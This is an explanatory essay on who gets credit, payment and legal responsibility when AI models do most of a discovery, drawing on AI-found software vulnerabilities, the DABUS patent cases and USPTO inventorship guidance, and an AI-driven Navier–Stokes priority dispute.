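# Credit and Responsibility When an AI Does Most of a Discovery

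## What has to be divided, and among whom

AI models now supply the central idea of many mathematical proofs, biological findings, inventions and reports of software flaws. By custom and law, a person who makes such a discovery is named on the paper or patent, may receive money, and must answer for the result if it is wrong or does harm. When a model does most of the work, journals, patent offices, courts and software companies have to decide who should get the credit and any money, and who should answer for the result, though most of their rules are written for human discoverers.

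In a hypothetical case, a security researcher gives a commercial AI model the source code of a free file-compression library used in thousands of products, with a one-line instruction to find a flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. While she sleeps, the model works through the code, hypothesizes that the library never checks a length value in the files it opens, builds a file that exploits the mistake, and drafts a report. In the morning she runs the file, sees the program crash, and sends the report to the two volunteers who maintain the library. They publish a fix three weeks later. Attackers compare the old and new code, identify the flaw, and use it to break into a hospital that has not yet installed the fix.

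A vulnerability, as the CVE Program's *Terminology* defines it, is a flaw in software, firmware, hardware or a service that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. The CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue these flaws, gives each one a public identifier, a CVE, so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. The record behind the identifier can name the finders. A bug bounty is a payment by a software owner or a sponsor to whoever reports a valid flaw. Coordinated disclosure means telling the maintainers privately and publishing once a fix is ready. The three weeks of silence in the invented case were an embargo, which CERT/CC, a coordination centre for software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, defines as an informal agreement among the participants not to publish before some future time. Attackers exploit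 a flaw "in the wild" when they use it against real targets rather than just test it.

Software vulnerabilities found with AI assistance are now common. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 1,061 of them, 14 of which attackers had exploited. Garrity, who works at the security company VulnCheck, combined disclosures from the AI company Anthropic with a collection by the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. The real figure is probably higher, because Google's threat analysts think that public data undercounts AI discoveries. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises their own study, in which monthly disclosures of all vulnerabilities doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,477 in July.

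Some of the 2026 cases come close to the invented one. Mascellino describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products that Hacktron AI discovered autonomously. One group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups followed within seven. According to VulnCheck, the researcher Naveen Sunkavally used Anthropic's model Claude to help find a flaw in ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs. Attackers have since exploited that flaw too.

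### Credit, payment, liability and accountability

If the researcher had found the flaw by reading the code herself, nobody would have needed to separate the credit from the responsibility. The CVE record would have named her, and she would have received any bounty. She would have answered the maintainers' questions, because she knew the answers, and she would have had to pay damages if a court had decided that she handled the flaw carelessly.

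Credit is recognition for a finding, such as authorship, inventorship, a named acknowledgement or a prize. Payment is the bounty here, and in other fields a licence fee or a royalty. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty. Accountability is the duty to answer questions about a finding, correct it and accept sanctions for it. Those sanctions need not come from a court, since a journal can retract a paper and a bounty programme can ban a reporter. So the researcher might owe the hospital nothing in law, but the maintainers could still fairly demand to know why her report listed the wrong versions of the library.

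Before AI models began finding security flaws, CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD*, a guide to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, already treated the finder of a flaw and its reporter as separate roles, though one person often fills both. When CERT/CC itself publishes a flaw, it credits the reporter unless the reporter asks otherwise. The distinction matters much more when the finder is a model, because the person credited may have done little except pass on the report.

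The duty to answer for a discovery suffers most. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a paper on collaboration between people and AI, describes "responsibility without ownership" in peer review and "ownership without credit" in creative work. It argues that disclosure fixes neither problem, because saying that a model took part does not establish who understands the resulting judgement, endorses it and answers for it. The researcher in the invented case could write "found with AI" at the top of her report and still be unable to explain why the crash happens only on some machines.

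One response is to assign all responsibility and credit to people or organisations. *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (2026), which sets out positions from the German research community that studies the universe and matter, places accountability and legal liability with a responsible person who ensures that people use AI tools correctly. It gives credit for success to the individual or organisation that designed, implemented and authorised the use of the AI, and none to the AI system. This approach ensures that someone is always accountable, but it is cruder as a rule for credit. It would give the researcher who typed one line the same credit as a colleague who spent a year steering a model towards a result, and the phrase "individual or organisation" does not settle whether the researcher or her employer authorised the use.

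Credit and blame may also be divided unfairly. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. Some experimenters suspect a credit-blame asymmetry, in which users of AI get less praise for good results but full blame for bad ones.

### The parties

Six parties have a possible claim or a possible burden, and the invented case contains all of them.

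| Party | Part in the invented case | Possible claim | Possible burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Found the flaw, drafted the report | Credit as finder | None that it could discharge |
| The operator | The researcher, who set the goal and sent the report | Credit, the bounty | Accountability for the report; liability if she was careless |
| The developer | The company that built the model | Credit, a share of the money | Liability if its safeguards were poor |
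| Earlier researchers | People who had published similar flaws in other libraries | Citation | Usually none |
| Those who check | The researcher again, and anyone else who reproduced the crash | Acknowledgement | Accountability for what they vouched for |
| Those who receive | The two maintainers; elsewhere an editor or a patent office | Credit for the fix | The labour of judging and repairing; blame for a slow or faulty fix |

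Unlike the other parties, the model has no money to compensate the hospital and no career that a sanction could damage. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) endorses the major publishers' rule that an AI system cannot be an author, because it cannot take on epistemic responsibility or legal liability. Under that rule, the model's share of the credit either passes to someone else or lapses. In practice, the matter is unsettled. The credits field in the CVE Program's record format may name people, organisations or tools, and offers nine optional roles, including finder, reporter, analyst, tool and sponsor. The model fits the description of a finder, which "identifies the vulnerability", and also that of a tool, which people use in the discovery. CERT/CC's guide defines a finder more narrowly, as an individual or an organisation.

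The operator matters mainly as the person others can contact. *AICID* (2026), a proposal for unique identifiers for AI authors, points out that accountability cannot be traced without a structured link from the AI to the human who deployed it. In the invented case, the link is easy to see because the researcher signed the report. The link is harder to see when many agents at several institutions produce a finding, with some proposing ideas and others criticising or validating them. *Agentic Economies* expects such discoveries and warns that credit and money may become unfairly centralised unless someone records who contributed what.

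Developers are well placed to gain from such centralisation because they can also be operators. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is a six-month trial in which leading AI companies may issue CVE identifiers for flaws they discover. If the software's supplier does not issue identifiers itself, and no other authorised body has acted, the AI company can assign one and publish the record after 72 hours. The same company can then be developer, operator, finder and record-keeper. The pilot requires reproducible evidence, human validation, and notice to the supplier or maintainers before public disclosure.

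Earlier researchers are easy to forget because a model's output may not point to them. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) explains that generative models combine patterns from large numbers of documents without keeping the citation links, so a finding may contain ideas whose originators get no credit. Suppose a student had described the same missing length check in another library five years earlier, and her blog post was in the training data. The researcher would have no way to know. Human authors forget their sources too, but they can usually say what they have read.

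The maintainers received a lot of work they had not asked for. At a CVE Program (2026) forum on 30 July, Stig Palmquist, of a network that archives open-source Perl software, said that maintainers were getting more reports, with more duplicates and false alarms, and that the length of AI-generated submissions made the real findings harder to assess. He wanted stronger rewards for fixing flaws as well as for finding them. Deana O'Meara of the chipmaker NVIDIA said that as discovery gets easier, the hard part becomes validating, coordinating and repairing. If that is right, a system that reserves its credit and money for finders rewards only the easier part of the work.

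### The steps of a discovery

Saying that a model did "most" of a discovery lumps together several different kinds of work: choosing the problem, having the central idea, carrying it out, checking it and explaining it. A model can do nearly all of one kind and none of another.

So far, people have mostly chosen the problems, at least in the natural sciences. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, look at several celebrated results, including a candidate drug for an eye disease and millions of candidate crystal structures. In each, human researchers had specified the problem, provided the data and defined success. The paper's running example is the search for a solid material to carry ions inside a battery. A generative system can propose materials that score well on any property its users name, but somebody has to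 decide whether the field most needs better conductivity, better stability or easier manufacture. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, is much more hopeful about automating science, but still lists picking out important questions, rather than merely tractable ones, among the things people do better. In the invented case, the researcher chose the library and the kind of flaw. That was a real but small choice, and a goal such as "look through popular software and report anything serious" would have left most of it to the model.

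In her case, the model alone came up with the central idea, that the library never checks the length value. But if she had suspected the length handling from the start and asked the model only to confirm it, the finished report could have looked the same. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the result who contributed what. This is especially awkward for US patent law, where inventorship depends on conception, the forming of a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention in someone's mind.

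How much of the execution an AI does depends on the type of system. King distinguishes an AI scientific assistant, which supports particular tasks under close human direction, from an agentic system, which plans and runs many computational steps by itself, and from a self-driving laboratory, which selects, performs and analyses physical experiments within a domain that people have defined. A self-driving laboratory may do almost all of the execution but have no part in choosing the field. King reserves the term "AI Scientist" for a system that combines hypotheses, experiments, interpretation and the revision of theories, so a model that writes a research paper does not necessarily qualify.

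Checking differs more from field to field than any other step. Bisht and colleagues note that in mathematics a proof assistant, a program that verifies each line of a formal proof, accepts a result or returns a detailed error within seconds. For a new battery material, a standard quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability, while trying to make the material can take months and produce a measurement that someone must then interpret. A person who vouches for a finding risks little when a machine can check it, but when people must check it, that can take far more work than the other steps. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI, and Garrity could trace only 126 of them to published CVEs. The remaining findings were not necessarily false, since an unpublished finding may be waiting for a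 reviewer or a fix. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the July forum that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no human changes, but that people reviewed them anyway.

The remaining task is to explain why the result holds, how far it extends and what it depends on. A model can easily draft the explanation, but the maintainers and the hospital's lawyers will write back to the researcher. Authorship criteria in many journals likewise require a person who can answer for the work, whoever or whatever had the idea. Credit tends to go to the source of the idea, while accountability tends to fall on whoever checks and explains the result. The researcher contributed a one-line goal, a test run and her signature, which are a weak basis for giving her credit but a fairly strong one for holding her accountable.

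## DABUS and the rule that only people can be inventors

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for twenty years, in exchange for publishing how it works. The right belongs first to the inventor, who can pass it on to an employer or a buyer. A patent office therefore needs to know who had the idea before anyone can own the patent.

Since 2018 Stephen Thaler, an American technologist, has been asking patent offices and courts to accept a machine as an inventor. He says DABUS, an AI system he built and owns, came up with two inventions on its own. The law firm Jones Day, in *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022), describes them as a beverage container based on fractal geometry and a light beacon that flashes in a new way to attract attention. Thaler applied for British patents in autumn 2018, stating on the forms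 that he was not the inventor, and for US patents in July 2019, naming DABUS as the sole inventor. He submitted the inventor's declaration on DABUS's behalf and filed a document that purported to transfer all of DABUS's rights to him.

These were test cases. As the UK Supreme Court explained in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Thaler and his collaborators want to establish that AI systems can make inventions and that the owners of those systems can patent them. To do that, they needed an invention with no human inventor, so Thaler declared that he had trained DABUS only in general knowledge of the field, that he had not built it to solve any particular problem, and that the machine, rather than a person, had identified its output as new and important. The US patent office did not dispute his account, and the British courts assumed it was true. Because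 nobody checked it, the rulings are not evidence that DABUS can invent anything.

### The American and British rulings

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) refused to accept DABUS as an inventor, and a district court upheld the refusal. The case then went to the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the court set aside what it called "metaphysical matters" and looked to the Patent Act, which defines an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered something. In an earlier case about a different statute, the US Supreme Court had read "individual" to mean a human being unless Congress indicated otherwise. The rest of the Patent Act supported the same reading. It refers to the inventor as "himself or herself", never "itself", and requires the inventor to swear that he or she believes he or she made the invention.

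Thaler also pointed out that the Act allows "whoever" invents something to obtain a patent, and that elsewhere in the Act "whoever" includes companies. The Federal Circuit answered that an applicant must still meet the Act's definition of an inventor. Thaler then argued that a ban on machine inventors would breach another clause, which says that how an invention was made does not count against its patentability. The judges read that clause as a rule about obviousness that had no bearing on who may be an inventor. In their reading, it means an invention can qualify even if it came out of routine testing instead of a flash of genius. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

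The British litigation also dealt with ownership. Under the Patents Act 1977, only three kinds of people can receive a patent: the inventor, someone who was already entitled to the invention when the inventor made it (typically an employer), and anyone who acquired the right from either of them. Lord Kitchin, writing for a unanimous UK Supreme Court, held that an inventor must be a natural person, meaning a human being. So DABUS was not an inventor, and it had no rights for Thaler to acquire.

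Thaler also argued that he owned whatever his machine produced. He relied on the doctrine of accession, under which the farmer who owns a cow also owns its calf. Lord Kitchin replied that accession concerns tangible property that comes from other tangible property. He saw no principled basis for extending the doctrine to the concepts and descriptions DABUS had produced.

In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Birss had dissented. He agreed that a machine cannot be an inventor, but he would have let the applications proceed because Thaler had honestly stated who he believed had devised the inventions and why he claimed the right to them. He thought it was not the patent office's job to decide whether that claim was sound. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys supported him. The UK Supreme Court accepted that the office should not investigate plausible statements about inventors, but held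 that it could reject a statement that was legally impossible on its face.

### The rest of the world

The European Patent Office (EPO) grants patents under the European Patent Convention. One of its boards of appeal ruled in *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021) that a machine is not an inventor under that treaty. The right to a European patent belongs initially to the inventor, so the inventor must be someone with the legal capacity to hold rights. *T 0528/25* (2026), a post on the blog Just Patent Law, points out that the EPO's boards write "legally capable person" rather than "human". It speculates that if a country gave AI agents some legal capacity, they might be able to qualify as inventors.

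Thaler did win twice. South Africa, whose patent office checks the form of an application but does not examine the invention, granted a patent with DABUS as inventor. In Australia, a single Federal Court judge, Justice Beach, ruled for him in 2021. Beach reasoned that "inventor" is an agent noun, like "computer" or "dishwasher", which can refer to a person or a thing, and that nothing in the Australian statute excluded machines. The court's full bench reversed the ruling in April 2022, holding that the right to a patent has to originate with a human inventor. Courts in New Zealand and South Korea have also ruled against Thaler.

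In June 2024 the German Federal Court of Justice also required a human inventor, but it set a low threshold. According to the summary in the EPO's *T 0528/25* (2026), a human contribution that significantly influenced the overall success is enough, and its type or intensity is not decisive. Thaler could therefore name himself as the inventor. The court let him add that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention, because it considered the addition legally irrelevant. In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court also accepted Thaler as the inventor. He had at least helped to supply data and train DABUS, had accepted its finished solutions, and had recognised that they were inventions eligible for protection.

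In Britain, Thaler's earlier statements counted against him. On 22 December 2023, two days after he lost in the UK Supreme Court, he filed new forms in Britain and at the EPO that named himself as inventor, each with a note still maintaining that DABUS had conceived the invention. *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025) recounts that the British hearing officer found clear evidence that Thaler had never believed himself to be the inventor, and refused to accept the change. The High Court upheld that decision in September 2025. The law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out that the ruling was narrow, since it concerned whether Thaler's statement of belief was "obviously defective" and the judge declined to consider the US, German and Swiss materials.

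The EPO reached the same result in February 2026. Thaler's form and his note contradicted each other, so the board could not tell whom he was naming. He tried the wording that the German court had accepted, but the European form is meant for applicants who are not the sole inventor, and the extra words on it left it unclear whether the machine was a second inventor. In January 2026 he submitted a form with only his own name on it. The board conceded that this might, at first sight, have solved the problem of naming the inventor, but refused to consider the form because he could have filed it much earlier. At a hearing in the first instance, the chairman had twice invited him to make a new request, and Thaler had declined.

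All these bodies except South Africa's patent office and the Australian judge decided that only a person can be named as an inventor. Singh, Sareen and Joshi (2026) report in *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* that the US, the EU and India all require human inventors. The courts settled less about whether anyone can patent an invention that no human conceived. The Federal Circuit said it was not deciding whether inventions that people make with AI assistance can be patented. The UK Supreme Court declined to say whether advances that machines generate autonomously should be patentable, which it regarded as a matter of policy. But Lord Kitchin was clear that current law, under the 1977 Act, gives nobody a right to patent them. He added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

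The EPO board took a more relaxed view, reasoning that an invention developed with AI always requires some human input, so an applicant can in principle find a person whose causal contribution qualifies. But it declined to say how much contribution is enough. American law is more developed on that question.

### Conception and the Pannu factors

Under US law, an inventor must have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the whole of it. In its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the USPTO explains, citing earlier court decisions, that the inventor must have settled on a specific answer to the problem. A broad aim, or a plan for investigating it, does not count as conception. The idea must also be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research or experiment. Carrying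 it out, for instance by building the device or synthesising the compound, is called reduction to practice and does not normally make someone an inventor.

Inventors often work together, and then nobody may have conceived the whole thing alone. For such cases US courts use three factors that take their name from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 decision. Each joint inventor must:

1. play a significant part in conceiving the invention or reducing it to practice;
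2. add something whose quality is more than trivial beside the invention as a whole;
3. give the real inventors more than an account of familiar concepts or of what the field already knows.

A person who fails any one of the three factors is not an inventor. The first factor mentions reduction to practice only to cover cases where it happens at the same moment as conception, so it is not a general exception to the rule about conception. The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) explains that in unpredictable fields such as chemistry, people sometimes cannot form a definite idea of the invention until an experiment succeeds. In one case, an inventor had hoped that genetically altered yeast would produce particles of a certain size, and the court held that this hope did not count as conception.

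Two other cases that the office cites show how inventorship is decided between people. In one, Verhoef recognised that a dog harness needed a way to connect its cord to the dog's toes, and Lamb proposed how to do it. Recognising the problem did not make Verhoef the sole inventor, because Lamb's solution was a significant contribution. In the other, a scientist named Freeman used an automated search tool to identify 292 biological sequences, then ran experiments that showed which tumours express a certain protein. The court found this enough to make him a joint inventor of a cancer treatment, although he had not thought of the treatment himself. He had used a machine for part of the work, but he had also discovered something the invention depended on.

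### Two sets of guidance

The USPTO has published two documents on how these rules apply to AI. They guide examiners in handling applications but do not change the law, since only Congress and the courts can do that.

The USPTO's February 2024 guidance applied the *Pannu* factors even to a person working alone with a model. The office acknowledged that an AI system may perform acts that, "if performed by a human, could constitute inventorship". The system could not be listed as an inventor, but the office still asked whether the human had contributed significantly alongside it, in effect treating the model as an unnamed co-inventor.

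Five principles accompanied the factors. Using AI does not disqualify a person who has contributed significantly. Presenting a problem to a model is not conception, but writing a prompt to elicit a particular solution could be a significant contribution. Recognising the value of a model's output or reducing it to practice is not enough by itself, but significantly improving the output can be enough, as can a successful experiment in some situations. Someone who designs or trains a system to solve a specific problem may be an inventor of what it produces. Owning or overseeing a system does not make someone an inventor.

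In November 2025 the USPTO, under a new director, withdrew that document. It reasoned that the *Pannu* factors are for assessing the contributions of several people, and a model is not a person, so joint inventorship does not arise when one human works with AI. The only issue is whether that human conceived the invention under the ordinary test. If several humans took part, the *Pannu* factors apply among them as if no AI had been involved. The office compared AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and research databases, and said they may "provide services and generate ideas" but remain tools of the person who conceived the invention.

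Commentators disagree about how much this changed. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), presents it as a clarification that removed confusion about joint inventorship. Rich and Borella (2025), on the blog *Patent Docs*, attribute the change to the new administration. They argue that both documents rest on the same court decisions, but that the new director wants examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant patents. They compare it to a sports league that keeps its rules but tells the referees to watch for different things.

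That seems right as a description of the purpose, but read literally, the friendlier 2025 guidance sets a harder test than the 2024 guidance did. A lone human previously needed to make a significant contribution to the conception, but now she must have conceived the complete invention, because there is no other person who could have conceived the rest.

### A chemist, a model and a molecule

Suppose a chemist wants a drug that blocks an enzyme a virus needs to reproduce. She types this goal into a general-purpose model and adds that patients should be able to take the drug as a pill. The model proposes one molecule, predicts that it will work, and outlines a standard way to make it. She makes the molecule, tests it on the enzyme, and finds that the prediction was correct. Her employer wants to patent the molecule.

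Under the February 2024 guidance, her claim to be an inventor looks weak at first. Her goal is general, and like Verhoef, she recognised a problem that someone or something else solved. Making the molecule by a standard method is only reduction to practice. Recognising its value does not help her much, because any competent chemist could see it from the test result.

Her best argument is that chemistry is unpredictable. Nobody could be sure that the molecule would block the enzyme until she tried it, so she could argue that the experiment completed the conception. The office allowed for this "in certain situations" and cited Freeman's case in support. But Freeman discovered something new through his experiments, while she confirmed what the model had already predicted. Oddly, her claim also weakens as models get better at predicting which molecules will work. On these facts, the molecule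 most likely has no inventor.

The November 2025 version is shorter, and its result is less certain. A strict examiner would say that the chemist had only a general goal, which is not conception, and that the definite idea of the molecule came from the model. A lenient one would say that once she had read and understood the proposal, she had a complete and definite idea of the molecule and could describe it in full. The USPTO quotes an old Supreme Court decision about Samuel Morse, the telegraph inventor, in which the Court said it made no difference whether an inventor got his information from books or from conversation with experts. On that view, the chemist could still be the inventor, because the model would count as a source of information, as a book does.

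The strict reading fits the case law better. Morse used information from others to arrive at his own solution, whereas the chemist received hers finished. The same guidance keeps the rule that a person must have helped create a new plant to qualify for a plant patent, and that noticing the plant is unique and reproducing it is not enough. It would be strange if noticing were enough for molecules. But the office left the case unresolved, and an examiner told to be flexible would have reasonable grounds for granting the patent.

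Small changes to what the chemist does can matter a great deal:

| What the chemist did | February 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated the goal, then made and tested the molecule by standard methods | Probably not an inventor | Not on a strict reading; possibly on a lenient one |
| Wrote a detailed prompt to elicit a particular kind of structure | Possibly an inventor | Inventor only if she already had a definite solution in mind |
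| Redesigned the molecule after the first version failed | Inventor of the new version, if her change was significant | Inventor if she worked out the final structure |
| Devised an original way of making it | Inventor of the method, but not thereby of the molecule | The same |

The last row depends on how patents are written. A patent ends with numbered claims, each defining something the owner can stop others from doing. In 2024 the USPTO required that at least one human have contributed significantly to every claim. The employer might therefore get a patent on the chemist's method but not on the molecule, which is usually worth far more.

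Nobody else is likely to qualify as an inventor in her place. The company that developed the model did not train it to work on this enzyme, and owning the model does not make anyone an inventor. If the company had built a specialised system to find inhibitors of this enzyme, its engineers would have had an argument for inventorship under the 2024 principles. The newer document has no equivalent passage, so they would have to show that they had conceived a molecule they had never seen.

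### When there is no inventor

Under the 2024 guidance, applicants had to cancel or amend any claim to which no human had contributed significantly. Applicants can normally correct a mistake about inventors by substituting the right names, but such a claim has no human inventor to name. The 2025 document does not go through these steps, but the statute still requires applicants to name a true inventor. If the office grants the patent anyway, a competitor whom the owner sues can argue that it is invalid. For that reason, Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, proposes that buyers and investors treat doubt about who invented what as a separate risk and lower the price they pay for AI-assisted inventions to reflect it.

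The applicant can end up worse off than if it had never applied. Patent offices generally publish applications before they decide on them, and once the molecule is public anyone may make it. Thaler faced a similar problem in Britain, where the hearing officer refused to treat his later application as a continuation of the earlier one and observed that the earlier one, which had been published, would probably destroy the novelty of the later one. A company that doubts whether it has a human inventor may prefer to keep the invention secret, which works fairly well for a manufacturing process but hardly at all for a food container.

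This gives applicants a strong motive to overstate the human contribution, and examiners are unlikely to catch them. The USPTO presumes that the people named on the form are the true inventors. The EPO does not check whether the named person devised the invention, as the law firm CMS explains in *DABUS at the European Patent Office*. In the UK Supreme Court, a judge asked Stuart Baran, counsel for the British patent office, what would have happened if Thaler had named himself as the inventor. According to the High Court's record, Baran answered that there would have been no objection and "we wouldn't be here today". The office does not check that the named person exists.

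Applicants also have some reasons to disclose an AI's role. Thaler told the EPO that he had attached his notes partly because falsely claiming to be an inventor is a crime in many countries, including the US. The 2024 guidance restated American applicants' duty to disclose evidence that a model had made a named inventor's supposed contribution. That duty comes from older regulations and still applies now that the guidance has been withdrawn, but the 2025 version does not mention it. In a lawsuit, the competitor would have good reason to demand the chemist's prompts and the model's replies, but most patents never reach court.

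Morgan Lewis advises companies to document the human contribution and to avoid naming AI systems in their applications. This is sensible legal advice, but it leaves the record of who did what to people who could lose the patent if the machine's share looked too large. Thaler gave patent offices an unusually candid, perhaps exaggerated, account of the machine's part, and as a result he lost his applications in the US, Britain, Australia and elsewhere.

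### Should the machine or its operator have the right?

Thaler's main policy argument, which he made to the Federal Circuit, is that patents for AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation and public disclosure. The court dismissed this as speculative. The standard reply is that a machine has no use for a reward. A US district court gave this reply when it ruled against Thaler in a copyright case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2023), writing that "[n]on-human actors need no incentivization" from exclusive rights, a passage the USPTO quotes. The US Supreme Court declined to review that case on 2 March 2026, according to *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026).

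The reply is correct about machines but leaves out the people who pay for them. Most of the expense of developing a drug comes after the molecule has been identified, when a company has to test it in animals and patients. If a rival could copy any drug that passed those tests, fewer companies would pay for them. This is a good reason to let somebody own the molecule, but not to call the model an inventor, since the company would have the same incentive if the patent application named no inventor.

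A better argument for naming the machine is honesty. An inventor's name on a patent is a form of credit, and it is also public information about where the invention came from. If the law requires a human name, many patents will name people who only typed a goal and ran a test. Under the EPO's first DABUS ruling, applicants may describe the machine's part elsewhere in the application, but the second ruling shows how little room they have to do so. An applicant may disclose that she used AI, but if she adds that the AI conceived the invention and recognised its importance, she contradicts the form on which she named a human inventor. A separate field for AI systems, carrying no legal rights, would remove the contradiction.

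The USPTO argued in 2024 that patents of this kind could hinder future human inventors by "locking up innovation created without human ingenuity". The danger is greatest when ideas take little effort to produce. A company could ask a model for a million molecules and claim every one that looked promising. Defenders of such patents can answer that an invention must still be new and not obvious to a skilled person in the field. That should rule out many of these claims, particularly if patent offices come to assume that the skilled person has a model too. But obviousness is a different test from inventorship, and it would not block a patent on an easily generated idea that was surprising.

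If someone is to own these inventions, the law has to determine who. Thaler argued before the EPO (2024) that an AI system's owner should have the rights to its inventions because the system cannot own them itself. That was simple in his case because he had built, trained, owned and used DABUS. The chemist, however, rents her model from the company that developed it. Under Thaler's rule, her molecule would belong to the developer, which knows nothing about her enzyme and has spent nothing on testing. The incentive argument instead supports giving the rights to the operator, who chose the problem and will pay for the trials.

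A legislature could write that rule. British law already gives employers the inventions that employees make in the course of their normal duties, if those duties could be expected to produce inventions. The comparison is imperfect, because an employer's right comes from a human inventor, and the chemist's company would have no such inventor. A developer could also undo the rule by contract, by requiring its customers to sign over part of what they find.

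The German and Swiss courts reached much the same conclusion by different reasoning. They treat the operator as the inventor as long as her contribution had some real influence on the result. The law firm Marks & Clerk, in *A machine is not an inventor within the meaning of the EPC*, welcomes this kind of solution as practical, because some human always sets up the AI, trains it or spots the invention in its output. It needs no new legislation, and it lets applicants tell the truth. But it counts people who invented very little as inventors, and it gives little basis for choosing between them, because the chemist, the engineers who trained the model and the colleague who noticed the promising result all made a causal contribution.

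A statute could give the patent to the AI's operator and require the machine's part to be recorded, which would separate the financial reward from the credit. The company could have its patent without anyone pretending that the chemist thought of the molecule. Some operators would still be rewarded for ideas that cost them almost nothing, so a legislature might reasonably offer a shorter term or require proof of investment. Judges cannot set those terms. Keystone Law, the firm that acted for Thaler, wants legislators to take up the question, and Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing, one of the British judges who ruled against him, said that patents on machines' inventions would require an amendment to the Act.

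## Navier–Stokes: two teams, several models and a dispute over priority

Nobody can patent a theorem, so the main reward for proving one is credit, which by custom goes to whoever proves it first. In September 2026, two teams that had relied heavily on AI announced closely related results on fluid motion about twelve hours apart. One team had used models that the other team's company sells, and the two teams disagree about how the company's team came to work on the problem.

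### What the problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. They describe how a fluid's motion changes under pressure, friction and outside forces, and people use them to design aircraft, forecast the weather and study blood flow. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call a singularity, or blowup. No real fluid moves infinitely fast, so a blowup would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid. Friction works against blowup by smoothing out the motion. The simpler Euler equations leave friction out, and researchers often work on both sets in parallel.

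The answer has little practical use. Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote on 3 September that it would not radically change how people model the weather. But the problem is famous, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

The official description, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, contains four statements, and a proof of any one solves the problem. In A and B, smooth flows stay smooth forever when no outside force acts on them. In C and D, some flow breaks down, and the proof may use an outside force as long as it is smooth. Without that condition, the proof could use an infinite force to cause the breakdown.

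### How the proofs came about

For years, most researchers looked for a blowup by simulating one on a computer and then proving that the simulation's errors did not matter. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Luis Martínez-Zoroa instead built a flow out of infinitely many layers, without using computers, in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Diego Córdoba supervised.

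Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, sketches the method with the equation N(u) = f, where u is the flow, f is the outside force and N stands for the law of motion. Suppose a well-behaved flow u₁ needs a force f₁. Adding a finer ripple u₂ changes the force needed to f₁ + f₂. If the ripple is fairly large and the extra force is tiny, one can repeat the step for ever with finer and finer ripples. The speed then grows without limit while the total force stays under control. In a shorter post, Tao (2026) adds that the coarser part of the flow amplifies each ripple exponentially, so the ripple becomes dominant just in time for the next one.

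By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a rough force. Each layer's force was smooth, but the sum of infinitely many was not.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, set out to close that gap. They used several companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of a year, until they obtained a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations in August 2026. He called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". The proof passed checking in Lean, a proof assistant, and they began rewriting it for human readers.

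OpenAI's effort was much shorter and much larger. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts that the company heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved. OpenAI then set a new internal model to work on all the open prize problems. For Navier–Stokes, it gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. It also gave agents some easier problems, and in about 50 hours nearly 100 agents found a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. The successful group of about 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and finished about 88 hours after the first agents had started.

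| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba develop the layered method | Published work |
| 15 August 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain the Euler blowup with a smooth force; the Lean check follows on 22 August | Buckmaster's account |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training its new model | OpenAI's account |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears the rumours and begins its effort | OpenAI's account |
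| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI | Buckmaster's account |
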